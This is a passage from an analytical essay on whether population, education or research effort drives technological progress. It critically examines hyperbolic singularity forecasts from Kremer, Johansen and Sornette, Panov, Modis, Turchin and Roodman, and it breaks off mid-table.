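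The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues instead that a small group of highly skilled people mattered most. With Hans-Joachim Voth, he concluded that the Industrial Revolution was carried "by the ingenuity and technical ability of a minority". Average literacy would be a poor measure of such a group, since the group was too small to affect the average.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer tested this idea in France, using sales of the *Encyclopédie*, an 18th-century collection of scientific and technical knowledge. One of its publishers kept a list of subscriptions to its most widely sold edition, printed from 1777 to 1779. The researchers matched 7,081 French subscriptions against 193 cities and found subscribers in 85 of them, ranging from 0.5 per thousand people in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence. The number of subscribers per head was unrelated to local literacy, so they could separate subscriptions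 from literacy in their analysis.

Between 1750 and 1850, the population of the average French city with subscribers to the Encyclopédie grew by about 67 percent, compared with 30 percent for cities without any. Larger cities were more likely to have subscribers, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer also compared cities of similar size in the same part of the country. Those with subscribers were still roughly 16 to 28 percent larger by 1850. An increase of one standard deviation in subscribers per head was associated with 0.3 standard deviations more growth. From 1700 to 1750, before French industrialisation, subscribers and city growth were not significantly related.

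Literacy did not consistently predict faster or slower city growth. But at a given time, higher literacy was associated with higher living standards, as measured by the height of army recruits. This is what one would expect if literate workers were more productive with existing methods, while a scientific elite introduced new ones.

Subscribers were also rich, so money could have been the real cause of growth. Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that neither total book sales nor the number of noble families explained growth, and that noble families made a difference only where there were also many subscribers. A survey of more than 14,000 firms from 1839 to 1847 gives more direct evidence. Firms in areas with more subscribers were more productive in industries where British inventors had taken out many patents, but not in old-fashioned industries.

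They do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* caused any of this. Subscriptions show where people interested in science lived, and those people may have settled there because of the local culture or institutions. The edition also came out almost thirty years into the period, so early growth might already have increased demand for it. But cities with scientific societies founded before 1750 show the same pattern.

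Two other weaknesses are more relevant to whether growth depended on average education or on an elite. First, the study measures literacy by department, a much larger area than a city, so it was less likely to detect an effect of literacy than of subscribers. Second, cities grow largely by attracting migrants. If engineers and workers moved from Valence to Lyon, Lyon would grow at Valence's expense, so differences between cities do not show how much an elite added to France as a whole.

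### Who gets the chance to invent?

If a small number of people produce most technological progress, a large population might still help by containing more of them. How much it helps depends on how many of them get the chance to use their abilities.

Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked US patent records to tax records to study who becomes an inventor. According to a summary by Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group, children whose parents are in the richest 1 percent are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Only 18 percent of inventors are women, and at the current rate of change it will take another 118 years for women to reach half.

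These gaps could reflect differences in ability, so the researchers also looked at the mathematics scores of New York school pupils aged about nine. High scorers were much more likely to become inventors, but only if their families were well off. Children from low-income families who scored in the top 5 percent were no more likely to become inventors than below-average pupils from affluent families.

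The finding about test scores, however, is based on few inventors. Mother Jones points out that the New York data contain only 452 inventors among 400,000 children, and that the gap between rich and poor really appears only among the highest scorers, which leaves very few inventors from poor families to count. The tenfold gap in the national data doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't measure lost talent. Differences in test scores account for half of that gap by about age fourteen, and some of those differences come from what children have had the chance to learn.

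*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compares talented people across countries using scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers all attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. It traces the later careers of all 4,710 contestants whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics and 2.6 percent more publications. A gold medallist with a doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading departments.

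Contestants from the poorest countries produced much less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and Agarwal and Gaule report that they had 34 percent fewer publications and 56 percent fewer citations. Those last two figures are too high because they are differences on a logarithmic scale, which convert to falls of about 29 percent and 43 percent.

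They also estimated how much mathematics the world loses. Contestants from low-income countries were 11 percent of the total, those from lower-middle-income countries 23 percent and those from upper-middle-income countries 18 percent. Multiplying each group's share by its shortfall gives

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.10

so contestants would have published about 10 percent more if all of them had been as productive as those from rich countries. For citations, the figure is 17 percent.

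This study cannot establish why the gap exists. Poorer countries have weaker universities, but their contestants may also have been less interested in a mathematics career and entered the Olympiad to get a university place. Some may have done equally valuable work outside mathematics, although medallists from poorer countries did not appear more often in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. Agarwal and Gaule studied only people who had overcome great obstacles to reach the Olympiad, and they regard their estimate as a lower bound on the effect of being born in a poor country.

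Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but supplied 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This suggests that many more talented teenagers never reach the competition. But part of the difference comes from the rules, which allow each country at most six contestants. China and India can therefore send no more than Belgium, whatever their schools are like.

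Both studies suggest that headcount sets the number of people who could contribute, while education and opportunity determine how many do. A country could therefore gain inventors while its population stays the same, or add millions of people and gain very few inventors.

### More researchers, smaller gains

Neither a bigger population nor better schooling guarantees faster progress if new ideas become harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this by dividing growth into two parts:

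growth rate of technology = research effort × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as the number of highly skilled workers that research spending could hire. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The economy's productivity therefore grows at a little over half its earlier rate. If research productivity keeps falling at the same pace, research effort would have to double about every thirteen years to keep growth constant.

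They found similar declines in particular industries, products and firms, including makers of computer chips. These cases matter because a fall in research productivity across the whole economy could mean that researchers had moved into fields that official output statistics measure badly. Chip density and crop yields are much easier to measure.

Research productivity on this definition can fall even if a researcher today has as many ideas as one in the 1930s. Suppose that ten researchers add ten ideas a year to a stock of 100, so technology grows by 10 percent a year. When the stock has reached 1,000, the same ten researchers still add ten ideas a year, but technology grows by only 1 percent. Research productivity has fallen by nine tenths, although each researcher still produces one idea a year.

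This evidence counts against any theory in which the growth rate depends only on the number of people. World population has more than tripled since 1930, so in Kremer's simple model technology should now grow more than three times as fast. The evidence also counts against simple education theories such as Romer's, in which a 23-fold rise in research effort would produce a 23-fold rise in growth. Each theory assumes that the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement, and the American record contradicts that assumption.

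A fall in the quality of researchers may explain part of the decline, because a field that expands may have to recruit less able people, and the Olympiad results suggest that the most able contribute far more than the rest. But to explain all of it, the average researcher would have to be about one fortieth as effective as in the 1930s, which is hard to believe. Dividing research spending by skilled wages also makes some allowance for quality, because less able researchers should earn less.

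The measure also counts only American research, although American technology draws on research done abroad, and it omits much of the invention outside formal research. If informal invention was more important in the 1930s than it is now, true research effort has risen less than 23-fold and the decline is smaller. The broad pattern is still strong evidence for the version of the idea production function in which progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. Headcount and education can both contribute to that growth, but neither necessarily produces a permanent acceleration.

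### A single measure for people and skills

Kwan Soo Shin has proposed combining headcount and education in one number, the Effective Cognitive Population. It also includes how ready a country is to use artificial intelligence:

ECP = N × H × (1 + A × C)

N is population. H is the expected productivity of a child born in the country, as a fraction of what the child could achieve with full health, education and employment. Shin derives it from a World Bank index. A measures digital infrastructure and innovation, and C measures regulation and ethics. Both range from 0 to 1 and come from an International Monetary Fund index. Shin leaves out that index's section on human capital to avoid counting skills twice.

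For example, a country with 100 million people, an H of 0.37, an A of 0.6 and a C of 0.5 has an Effective Cognitive Population of 100 × 0.37 × 1.3, or about 48 million. H ranges from 0.09 to 0.66 across the 144 countries studied. Before any adjustment for AI, one person in the highest-scoring country therefore counts as much as seven or eight people in the lowest-scoring one.

Shin tested how well each measure matches the total output of these countries in 2024. The last column gives the equation's typical error in predicting the output of a country that Shin left out of the calculation.

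| Measure | Share of variation in output explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 62% | factor of 3.1 |
| Headcount × human capital | 85% | factor of 2.1 |
| Effective Cognitive Population | 88% | factor of 1.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from human capital, as do most of the changes in rank. Of the 89 countries that move at least ten places from their headcount ranking, 76 do so before AI is added to the formula. Adding AI moves the typical country another two places.

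The formula gives all three parts the same weight, so doubling human capital (H) has the same effect as doubling the number of people. When Shin estimated the weights from the data, the exponents were 0.95 for population, 1.56 for human capital and 1.60 for the AI part. With these values, doubling the population multiplies output by 1.9, while doubling human capital multiplies it by 3. Shin rejects the hypothesis that all the weights are equal, mainly because of the difference between population and human capital.

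Some of the association between human capital and output runs from output to human capital, because rich countries can afford better schools and hospitals. The association therefore doesn't show that human capital is worth 1.56 times its weight in the formula. The right weight also depends heavily on what else is in the equation. Rich countries have more machines and buildings, and after allowing for capital per person, Shin finds that a country with 1 percent more capacity per head (everything in the formula except N) has only about 0.54 percent more output per head.

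The evidence for the AI part of the formula is weaker. The formula multiplies A by C, so good infrastructure earns little credit without good regulation, but a direct test found no evidence that the two strengthen each other. Shin defends the multiplication as a choice for planners, not as a finding about how economies work. Letting AI readiness add as much as 100 percent to a country's capacity is also a convention, and this part of the formula is much larger in rich countries than in poor ones.

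For a technology forecast, the bigger problem is that H has no term for the share of people who do research, so two countries with the same H could have very different numbers of scientists. H also describes the prospects of children born now, not the skills of today's adults. Shin tests H against output in a single year, so the test can't show how fast technology grows. Shin also warns against using H to argue that falling birth rates are harmless. H still describes a country's productive capacity better than headcount does.

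### Rich countries, early factories and the frontier

Much of the disagreement over headcount and education comes from treating three questions as one: why some countries are richer than others, why industrialisation began when and where it did, and what makes the world's best technology improve.

The evidence clearly favours education over headcount as an explanation for differences between countries today. Once Shin allows for capital and skills, a larger population makes almost no difference to output per head. Test scores are strongly associated with growth, though nobody has established exactly how much of the association is causal.

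Neither account explains the timing of industrialisation well. A growing connected population could explain why invention sped up over many centuries, but not why factories appeared in Britain in the 18th century. Mass schooling came too late in Britain to have started the process. Mokyr's skilled minority is the best candidate of the three, but the French evidence only shows where industry grew after it had begun. Most French cities with scientific elites already had them before 1750, when those cities grew no faster than others. Something else had to change first, and Squicciarini and Voigtländer suggest it was the arrival of useful new technology, much of it from Britain.

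Countries at the world frontier cannot grow by copying richer ones, so their growth depends on research effort and on how hard new ideas are to find. Headcount and education both matter because their effects multiply. Schooling helped to raise the share of people in research, and in Jones's accounting for the United States, that increase contributed more to economic growth than population growth did.

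Recovering lost talent could add to research effort for some time, but probably not enough on its own to keep growth going. American research effort has grown by a little over 4 percent a year since the 1930s. If the 10 percent loss among Olympiad contestants were typical of all research, recovering it would equal just over two years of that growth. Finding the talented children who never reach an Olympiad could add far more, especially in countries as large as China and India, where a small rise in the share of people doing research would add millions of researchers without any increase in population.

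## What goes wrong when a population curve is used to project technology?

Forecasting technology from population requires inferring the state of technology from the number of people alive and then extending the curve. The inference works differently before and after the demographic transition, and it also goes wrong when education and research grow at a different rate from population.

### Population grows faster than the technology behind it

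In Kremer's Malthusian model, population is proportional to technology raised to the power 1/(1−α), where 1 − α is land's share of output. Technology is therefore proportional to population raised to the power 1 − α. If population follows the hyperbola N = C/(t₀ − t), then

A = D/(t₀ − t)^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology and D is a constant. Population and technology both become infinite at t₀, but technology rises much more slowly on the way there. The table uses α = 2/3, which makes population proportional to the cube of technology.

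| Years left before the singularity | Population (relative to the first row) | Technology (relative to the first row) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 |

In a Malthusian economy, a population curve gives the right singularity date but exaggerates how much technology changes before then. Fifty years before the singularity, population takes 25 years to double, while technology takes almost 44. If a forecaster expects an invention to arrive once technology is twice as good as today's, and uses the population curve to date it, the forecast will be about 19 years too early.

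Combining technology's growth rate with population's feedback exponent causes a larger error. The exponent B is 1 for population but 3 for technology, because technology's growth rate is proportional to the cube of its level. When population grows by 2 percent a year, technology grows by two thirds of a percent. Either growth rate gives a singularity in 50 years when used with its own exponent, but technology's growth rate used with population's exponent gives 150 years.

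The amount of exaggeration also depends on how technology is defined. In Kremer's model, technology multiplies all output, so with a land share of one third, population is proportional to the cube of technology. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette write the model with technology multiplying only labour, which makes population proportional to the square of technology for the same land share. Both versions describe the same history, but a tenfold rise in population corresponds to a 2.2-fold improvement in technology under Kremer's definition and a 3.2-fold improvement under theirs.

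### Technology keeps improving after population growth slows

Once incomes start to rise, population stops exaggerating technological change and begins to understate it. Kremer's output equation, written in growth rates, gives the size of the error:

growth of technology = growth of income per head + (1−α) × growth of population

The Malthusian rule leaves out growth in income per head, so in a modern economy the forecast is too low by exactly that amount.

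Between 2000 and 2020, world population grew by about 1.2 percent a year. With α = 2/3, the Malthusian rule gives technological growth of 0.4 percent a year, or 8 percent over the two decades. If income per head grew by 2 percent a year, the full equation gives 2.4 percent a year, or about 61 percent in total. If population then shrank by 0.5 percent a year while incomes kept rising at the same rate, the Malthusian rule would show technology slowly declining, while the full equation would show it improving by 1.8 percent a year. The Malthusian rule's true error is somewhat smaller than these gaps, because better schooling and more machinery also raise incomes without new technology.

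Slower population growth does not rule out a technological singularity either. Johansen and Sornette show that technology can become infinite at a finite date even with a constant population, if existing knowledge and the capital invested in research together make research productive enough.

### Crediting headcount with the effect of education

In the long run, technology's growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/(1−φ), which Jones puts at about one third for the United States. Suppose research effort grows 4 percent a year, with 1.5 points coming from population growth and 2.5 from a rising share of people in research and from better-educated researchers. Technology then grows 1.33 percent a year.

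A forecaster who has only population data would divide 1.33 by 1.5 and conclude that each point of population growth adds 0.89 points to technological growth. The true figure is 0.33, so the estimate is too large by a factor of 4/1.5, or about 2.7. The next table shows what happens if population growth changes while the other two factors keep adding 2.5 points.

| Population growth (% a year) | Actual long-run growth of technology (% a year) | Forecast from population alone (% a year) |
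|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0 |

The forecast is right only while population keeps growing at 1.5 percent. It exaggerates the acceleration when population growth speeds up and the slowdown when population growth falls.

The same mistake can make the forecast date of a singularity much earlier. Kremer treated population as the only source of growth in research effort when he estimated ψ, the exponent for the effect of extra people on research, at 6/5. With his values for the other exponents, B is 1, so a Malthusian economy whose population grows by 2 percent a year is 50 years from a singularity. If research effort had in fact grown 2.7 times as fast as population, ψ would be 0.45, B would be 0.25 and the singularity would be 200 years away.

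A forecaster who leaves out education and wrongly attributes its effect to population size can still predict technology correctly as long as education and population grow in the same proportion. They stopped growing in proportion during the demographic transition.

### How closely do the data fix the date?

Even in the Malthusian period, when population and technology share a singularity date, the forecaster has to estimate that date. Johansen and Sornette tried several equations before arriving at 2052 plus or minus ten years, so their estimate may be less precise than it sounds.

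Johansen and Sornette's simplest fit to world population since the year 0 put the singularity in 2078. They then added oscillations that become faster as the singularity approaches, a pattern that physicists also find in materials about to break and that the pair had reported in stock markets before crashes. This reduced the typical error by about three quarters and moved the date to 2056. A second solution of the same equation gave 2079. But the equation has seven adjustable constants and the series had only 18 population estimates, so we would expect a much better fit even if the oscillations were not real.

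They tested how robust the date was by removing estimates from either end of the series and adding one for October 1999, when the United Nations expected population to reach six billion. Removing up to three of the earliest estimates moved the date by at most three years, but the most recent estimates affected it far more.

| Last population estimate used | Singularity date | Years between the last estimate and the singularity |
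|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

The predicted singularity stayed about 60 years away however recent the data were, so over three decades its date moved later by almost as many years. Adding one more estimate, less than two years after the previous one, moved the date by six years. Johansen and Sornette's 2052 plus or minus ten years covers the fits from 2043 to 2062, but they excluded the 2034 result because it disagreed with the others.

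The demographic transition should make the projected date of the singularity recede. Population growth slowed after 1970, and a curve that must become infinite can fit slower growth only by becoming infinite later. Johansen and Sornette recognised the slowdown and interpreted it as a sign that humanity had already entered the transition to a new regime. They compared it to the friction that stops a spinning coin before it completes an infinite number of turns. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the data after 1970 no longer follow the hyperbola and should not be used to date its singularity.

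The singularity date t₀ also depends on the exponent z (the inverse of B) when population is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)^z. At 2 percent growth, the singularity is 44 years away with an exponent of 0.88, about 50 with 1.01 and 57 with 1.14. In Johansen and Sornette's table, these three exponents are for a world stock-market index and the trial dates start at 2040, but Yakovenko cites them as results for population with trial dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. For population, Johansen and Sornette plotted fits for those three dates and found that the later dates fitted recent data better and early data worse.

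One fit to the Dow Jones share index gives a singularity date of 2053, close to the 2056 for population. This agreement is weak evidence that the two share a singularity, because the three best fits to the Dow give dates of 2053, 2046 and 2067. Their errors are within 0.3 percent of one another, so it is practically impossible to choose between them on quality of fit.

### Dating a singularity from milestones

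Other forecasters replace population with a list of milestones, such as the origin of life, farming and the printing press, and measure how quickly one follows another. The physicists Alexander Panov and Theodore Modis each independently compiled such a list in the early 2000s. The inventor Raymond Kurzweil used Modis's list for one of the graphs in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), so the graph and Modis's work are not independent evidence.

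Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it, has 27 entries, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Panov's has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov calculated the speed of change at each milestone by dividing one by the number of years until the next. A gap of 200 years gives a speed of 1/200 of a milestone a year.

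Neither Panov nor Modis fitted a simple hyperbola to these speeds, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did. He obtained

Modis's list: speed = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

Panov's list: speed = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01

Each curve accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variation in speed. Korotayev had many complaints about how the milestones were chosen, described and dated, and he began to take the lists seriously only when Modis's and Panov's gave nearly the same equation. Modis and Panov had not known of each other's work, used entirely different sources and chose mostly different events for long stretches of prehistory.

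Still, two people can work independently and share a habit. Recent events are better documented and seem more important, so a historian in 1900 might list events from 800, 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years earlier. The gaps between them are 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years. If the gaps continue to halve, infinitely many milestones must occur by 1900. Another historian with the same habit, writing in 2000, would find a singularity in 2000. Any list with events spread evenly over a logarithmic timeline gives a hyperbola with a singularity close to the date of the list.

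Korotayev notes that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated the date of a singularity from human history and got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. Readers today may find 2025 striking because it is close to the present, as 1921 was for readers in 1915.

The acceleration may still be real. Farming took far longer to spread than the telephone, and the first few billion years of life produced little that anyone would call a technological milestone. But the lists of milestones cannot separate a real acceleration from the tendency to remember more of the recent past.

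The early milestones don't help fix the date of the singularity, because a shift of thirty years is negligible over two billion years. Only the last few milestones matter, and these are the hardest to choose. On Modis's list, modern physics, the electric age and the aeroplane count as one milestone around 1900, and the next comes around 1950. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, that 50-year gap implies a singularity in 1900 + 2.054 × 50, or about 2003. The next gap, 45 years from 1950 to the Internet in 1995, implies 2042. The date of 2029 is a compromise between estimates that differ by decades.

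Modis's milestone for 1950 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. Listing them separately would leave gaps of only a few years between milestones and suggest a much earlier singularity. People also find out only later which inventions mattered. Someone compiling a list in 1950 would probably have included nuclear energy but might have missed the transistor.

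The projected date also depends on the method. Panov used his own list of events to calculate a singularity date of 2004, assuming that each gap between events was shorter than the last by a constant factor. Korotayev's hyperbola gives 2027 for the same events.

### An average of unlike forecasts

In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, which revises a 2019 article, the risk researcher Turchin (2021) argues that AI able to cause a global catastrophe could arrive before 2030. One table combines population, milestones and expert judgement. The argument also relies on trends in computer hardware and neural network performance, and on surveys of experts, so it does not depend entirely on hyperbolas. However, Turchin argues in one section that all hyperbolic projections converge around 2030.

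| Forecast | Original date | Turchin's updated date | What the forecast uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues (1960) | 2026 | none | population |
| Vinge (1993) | 2005–2030 | 2030 | judgement, mainly from hardware trends |
| Panov | 2004 | 2024 | milestones |
| Schmidhuber (2006) | 2040 | 2036 | milestones |
| Average | 2019–2025 | 2030 | |

The original dates range from 2004 to 2040, so they do not converge. The updated average of 2030 is the mean of 2030, 2024 and 2036, and it excludes the only forecast that uses population, for which Turchin gives no updated date. Vinge's entry is not a hyperbolic projection, and the table lists the last year of his range as his forecast.

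Removing Vinge's forecast leaves the average at 2030, because 2030 is halfway between the other two forecasts, 2024 and 2036. Those two are both based on milestones, but they are twelve years apart and neither predicts 2030. They are also not fully independent, since Turchin describes the milestones of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber as similar to Panov's. Averaging such forecasts can hide their disagreement but adds no information about when a singularity will happen.

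Turchin's update of Panov's date also depends on milestones chosen in hindsight. Panov found that each gap between milestones was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Extending this rule from milestones in 1830 and 1950 gives a singularity in about 2021. Turchin instead uses 1991, near the end of the Cold War and the start of the Internet revolution, and 2012, when neural networks began to outperform other methods. These are 21 years apart, so the next gaps are 7.9, 2.9 and 1.1 years, and so on, which add up to 12.6 years and give a date of 2024.6. If the last milestone had been 2015, the date would be 2029.

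The updated date is not independent evidence that AI is about to advance quickly, because the 2012 milestone is itself an advance in AI. The updated rule also required new revolutions around 2020 and 2023. Turchin wrote in 2021 that the Covid pandemic had changed how people lived, but he saw no other sign that history had accelerated significantly.

Turchin recognises that the population law had stopped working by the 1960s. He suggests that the total of people and computers is still growing very quickly, since many people own several phones, televisions, game consoles and other computers. Including computers addresses a weakness of headcount, because machines can contribute to research. But the total counts every device equally, even though a television contributes almost nothing to research and one laboratory computer may contribute more than a million phones do.

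A forecaster who adds computers to the population must decide how much each one counts. Suppose the world has 8 billion people and 30 billion computers. If each computer counts as one person, the total is 38 billion, almost five times the human population. If each counts as a thousandth of a person, the total is only 8.03 billion. Since nobody knows the right weight, the forecaster can choose one that keeps the curve hyperbolic after human population stops growing that way. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to measure how much research the machines do.

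Turchin reports that the number of students learning machine learning at major universities grew about tenfold between 2007 and 2017. World population grew by little more than 10% over the same period, so a forecast of AI based on population would have missed nearly all of this growth in research effort. Turchin adds that the growth cannot continue at the same pace for long, because new ideas bring diminishing returns and the world has only about 25 million programmers to recruit from.

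### A turning point towards slower change?

Korotayev obtained singularity dates of 2027 and 2029, which he interprets as an inflection point after which technological change slows, rather than a time of unprecedented speed. He believes this mainly because population growth followed a hyperbola with almost the same singularity date, but departed from that curve in the early 1970s, half a century before that date. He expects technological change to follow the same path and thinks the slowdown has already begun.

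He supports the connection with calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the human population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between successive milestones on Panov's list. The gaps between milestones shrank by about the same factor. If population grows hyperbolically and each milestone requires the same percentage increase, the speed of change must be proportional to the number of people.

This relation cannot explain all of Panov's curve, most of which covers the time before humans existed. It also gives an implausible result after the demographic transition. World population was about 5.3 billion at Panov's last milestone, the collapse of the communist bloc. The next milestone would require 2.67 times as many people, or 14 billion. That is well above the peak the United Nations expects, so the milestone would never arrive. Korotayev is right that a curve can end before its singularity,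 but slower population growth is poor evidence of slower technological progress when education and research keep growing.

Modis also expects a slowdown, for a different reason. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, the complexity accumulated in his milestones can represent either an approach to a singularity or the first half of a logistic curve, which later levels off, and Modis prefers the logistic curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update to his 2002 forecast, he notes that an exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none occurred. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields.

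Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as the latest milestone and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years before his logistic curve had predicted a milestone. This error is evidence against the logistic forecast, just as the missing milestones are evidence against the exponential one.

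The 2026 paper uses 14 milestones, beginning with the control of fire. Modis assumes they are all equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone that comes 50 years before the next therefore adds twice as much complexity as one that comes 100 years before the next. He fits a bell-shaped curve to the first 13 milestones, and the curve peaks at about the time of AI.

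Modis acknowledges that choosing milestones is subjective and calls the method approximate. Assuming that all milestones are equally important causes a further problem, because complexity then depends only on their dates. If AI proves far more important than the Internet, the calculation can reflect the difference only through the date of the next milestone, which nobody knows yet.

Modis also finds that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997 and leads his complexity curve by 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He says this does not prove causation. It is also weak evidence of any connection, because any two curves with a single peak will line up if one is shifted far enough in time.

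A 2025 paper applies the population curve directly to AI. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, look for a pattern of growth that AI might follow and choose human population, as the only known success of an intelligent species. They calculate the growth rate from 206 population figures, which they obtained by smoothing estimates from several sources. From about 1680 to 1966, population follows a hyperbola with a singularity in 2026. After 1966 it follows a different curve, on which the growth rate falls steadily:

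N = constant × (t − 1919)^1.1

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues conclude from this change that constraints within the system can prevent a singularity for both people and AI. But they fit no data on AI, and the constraints on AI may differ from those on population. The choice to have fewer children has no obvious counterpart in the production of computers. Shortages of energy and materials could slow AI, but estimating when requires data on both.

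The population curve may not predict even population well. It rises from about 8.1 billion people in 2024 to nearly 15 billion in 2100, far above the United Nations' forecast. A model that could be off by several billion people this century is a weak basis for forecasting technology by analogy.

### What would a match with rapid AI progress show?

Rapid progress in AI in 2026 does not support the 1960 population curve, even though the curve becomes infinite that year. The curve projected population and made no prediction about AI. The match in dates would support it only if population growth had continued to accelerate and the additional people had produced the advances in AI. By 2020, however, the world had less than a third of the people the curve projected.

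At least one forecast was also likely to match by chance. Suppose that a singularity forecast is equally likely to give any date from 2000 to 2080, and that a date within five years of 2026 counts as a success. A single forecast then has a 1 in 8 chance of success, and ten independent forecasts have a 74 percent chance of producing at least one. This is only an illustration, because published forecasts are not independent and tend to give dates within a few decades of when they were made. People also remember the forecast for 2026 more readily than those for 1921, 1981 or 2004.

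The timing does give some support to the less precise idea that more people produce more inventions, which would concentrate inventions in recent times, when most people have lived. On the 1960 curve, the century from 1860 to 1960 makes up only 5 percent of the period from the year 1 to 1960 but contains about 27 percent of all the years that people lived in that period. If each person had the same fixed chance of inventing something each year, that century would have the same share of the inventions, and growth in schooling and research would raise it further. A major invention such as advanced AI is therefore more likely in a populous, educated century than in an earlier one, with or without a singularity, but this reasoning doesn't narrow the date to a particular decade.

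A forecast would deserve more credit if its author had defined a measure of technology in advance, predicted how it would change, and been more accurate than an exponential trend. The updated version of Panov's rule comes closest to making such a prediction because it gives dates for a series of revolutions, but taken literally, it implies that infinitely many would occur by the middle of 2024.

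## Do economic and technological growth follow the same hyperbola?

World output looks like a better guide to technology than population because output kept growing quickly after people began to have fewer children. Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, is population multiplied by average income, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. If population growth slows from 2 to 1 percent a year while income growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, GWP still grows by about 4 percent a year, but a population curve shows only the slowdown.

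Roodman also prefers GWP because he considers it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. But for most of history, GWP and population give nearly the same information. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so Roodman's GWP for 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each in 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion. Early GWP figures therefore contain the same guesswork as the population estimates that Garfinkel criticised, and they can't serve as independent evidence of acceleration.

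### Roodman's model and the year 2047

Roodman fitted a hyperbolic equation with a random element to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form it is

growth rate of GWP = aY^B + δ + random shock

Y is GWP, and δ covers gains and losses that do not depend on the size of the economy, such as wear on machines. The shocks represent events like the Black Death, and their effects last because an economy that shrinks tends to grow more slowly afterwards. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling GWP raises its growth rate by about 46 percent.

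Roodman used the model to simulate alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one of them, gross world product (GWP) becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE. The median singularity date is 1527. When the simulations start from the actual GWP of 2019, the median becomes 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, the chance of avoiding it in the model is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure and the 95 percent range assume that the model's equation is right.

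Recent growth gives a reason to doubt the 2047 date. On a smooth curve with B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, GWP should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7 percent a year. With that growth rate and the same B, the singularity moves to about 2069.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and predicting the next value. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low values would be mixed at random. A jump to faster growth in the 19th century, followed by steadier growth, would explain the pattern better than a smooth hyperbola does. Roodman accepts that his model can't fully account for a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

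AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* analyzed a different GWP series and found a similar relationship, with B between about 0.5 and 0.75. The projected singularity date depends heavily on the period used. Growth from the year 1 to 500 gives a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 gives one around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 gives one in the late 20th century. AI Impacts notes that actual growth fell well behind the trend during the 20th century.

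Roodman does not expect infinite output either. His equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that reaches everyone instantly, whereas people need time to develop and adopt real inventions. When he ran a version in which the economy uses up natural resources, output rose explosively, exhausted the resources and then collapsed. He concludes that infinity is a sign of instability, and that the world economy could grow enormously, shrink or do both in turn. This is a reasonable warning about forecasts of steady growth, but a model that allows both explosion and collapse is of little use for predicting when technology will reach any particular level.

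### Why technology and output could share a date

Doubling workers, machines and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Roodman uses this example to show why technology is essential for acceleration. The table extends his example. All inputs start at 1, and each input that can grow increases by current output every generation.

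| Generation | Inputs if technology stays at 1 | Output | Inputs and technology if both grow | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
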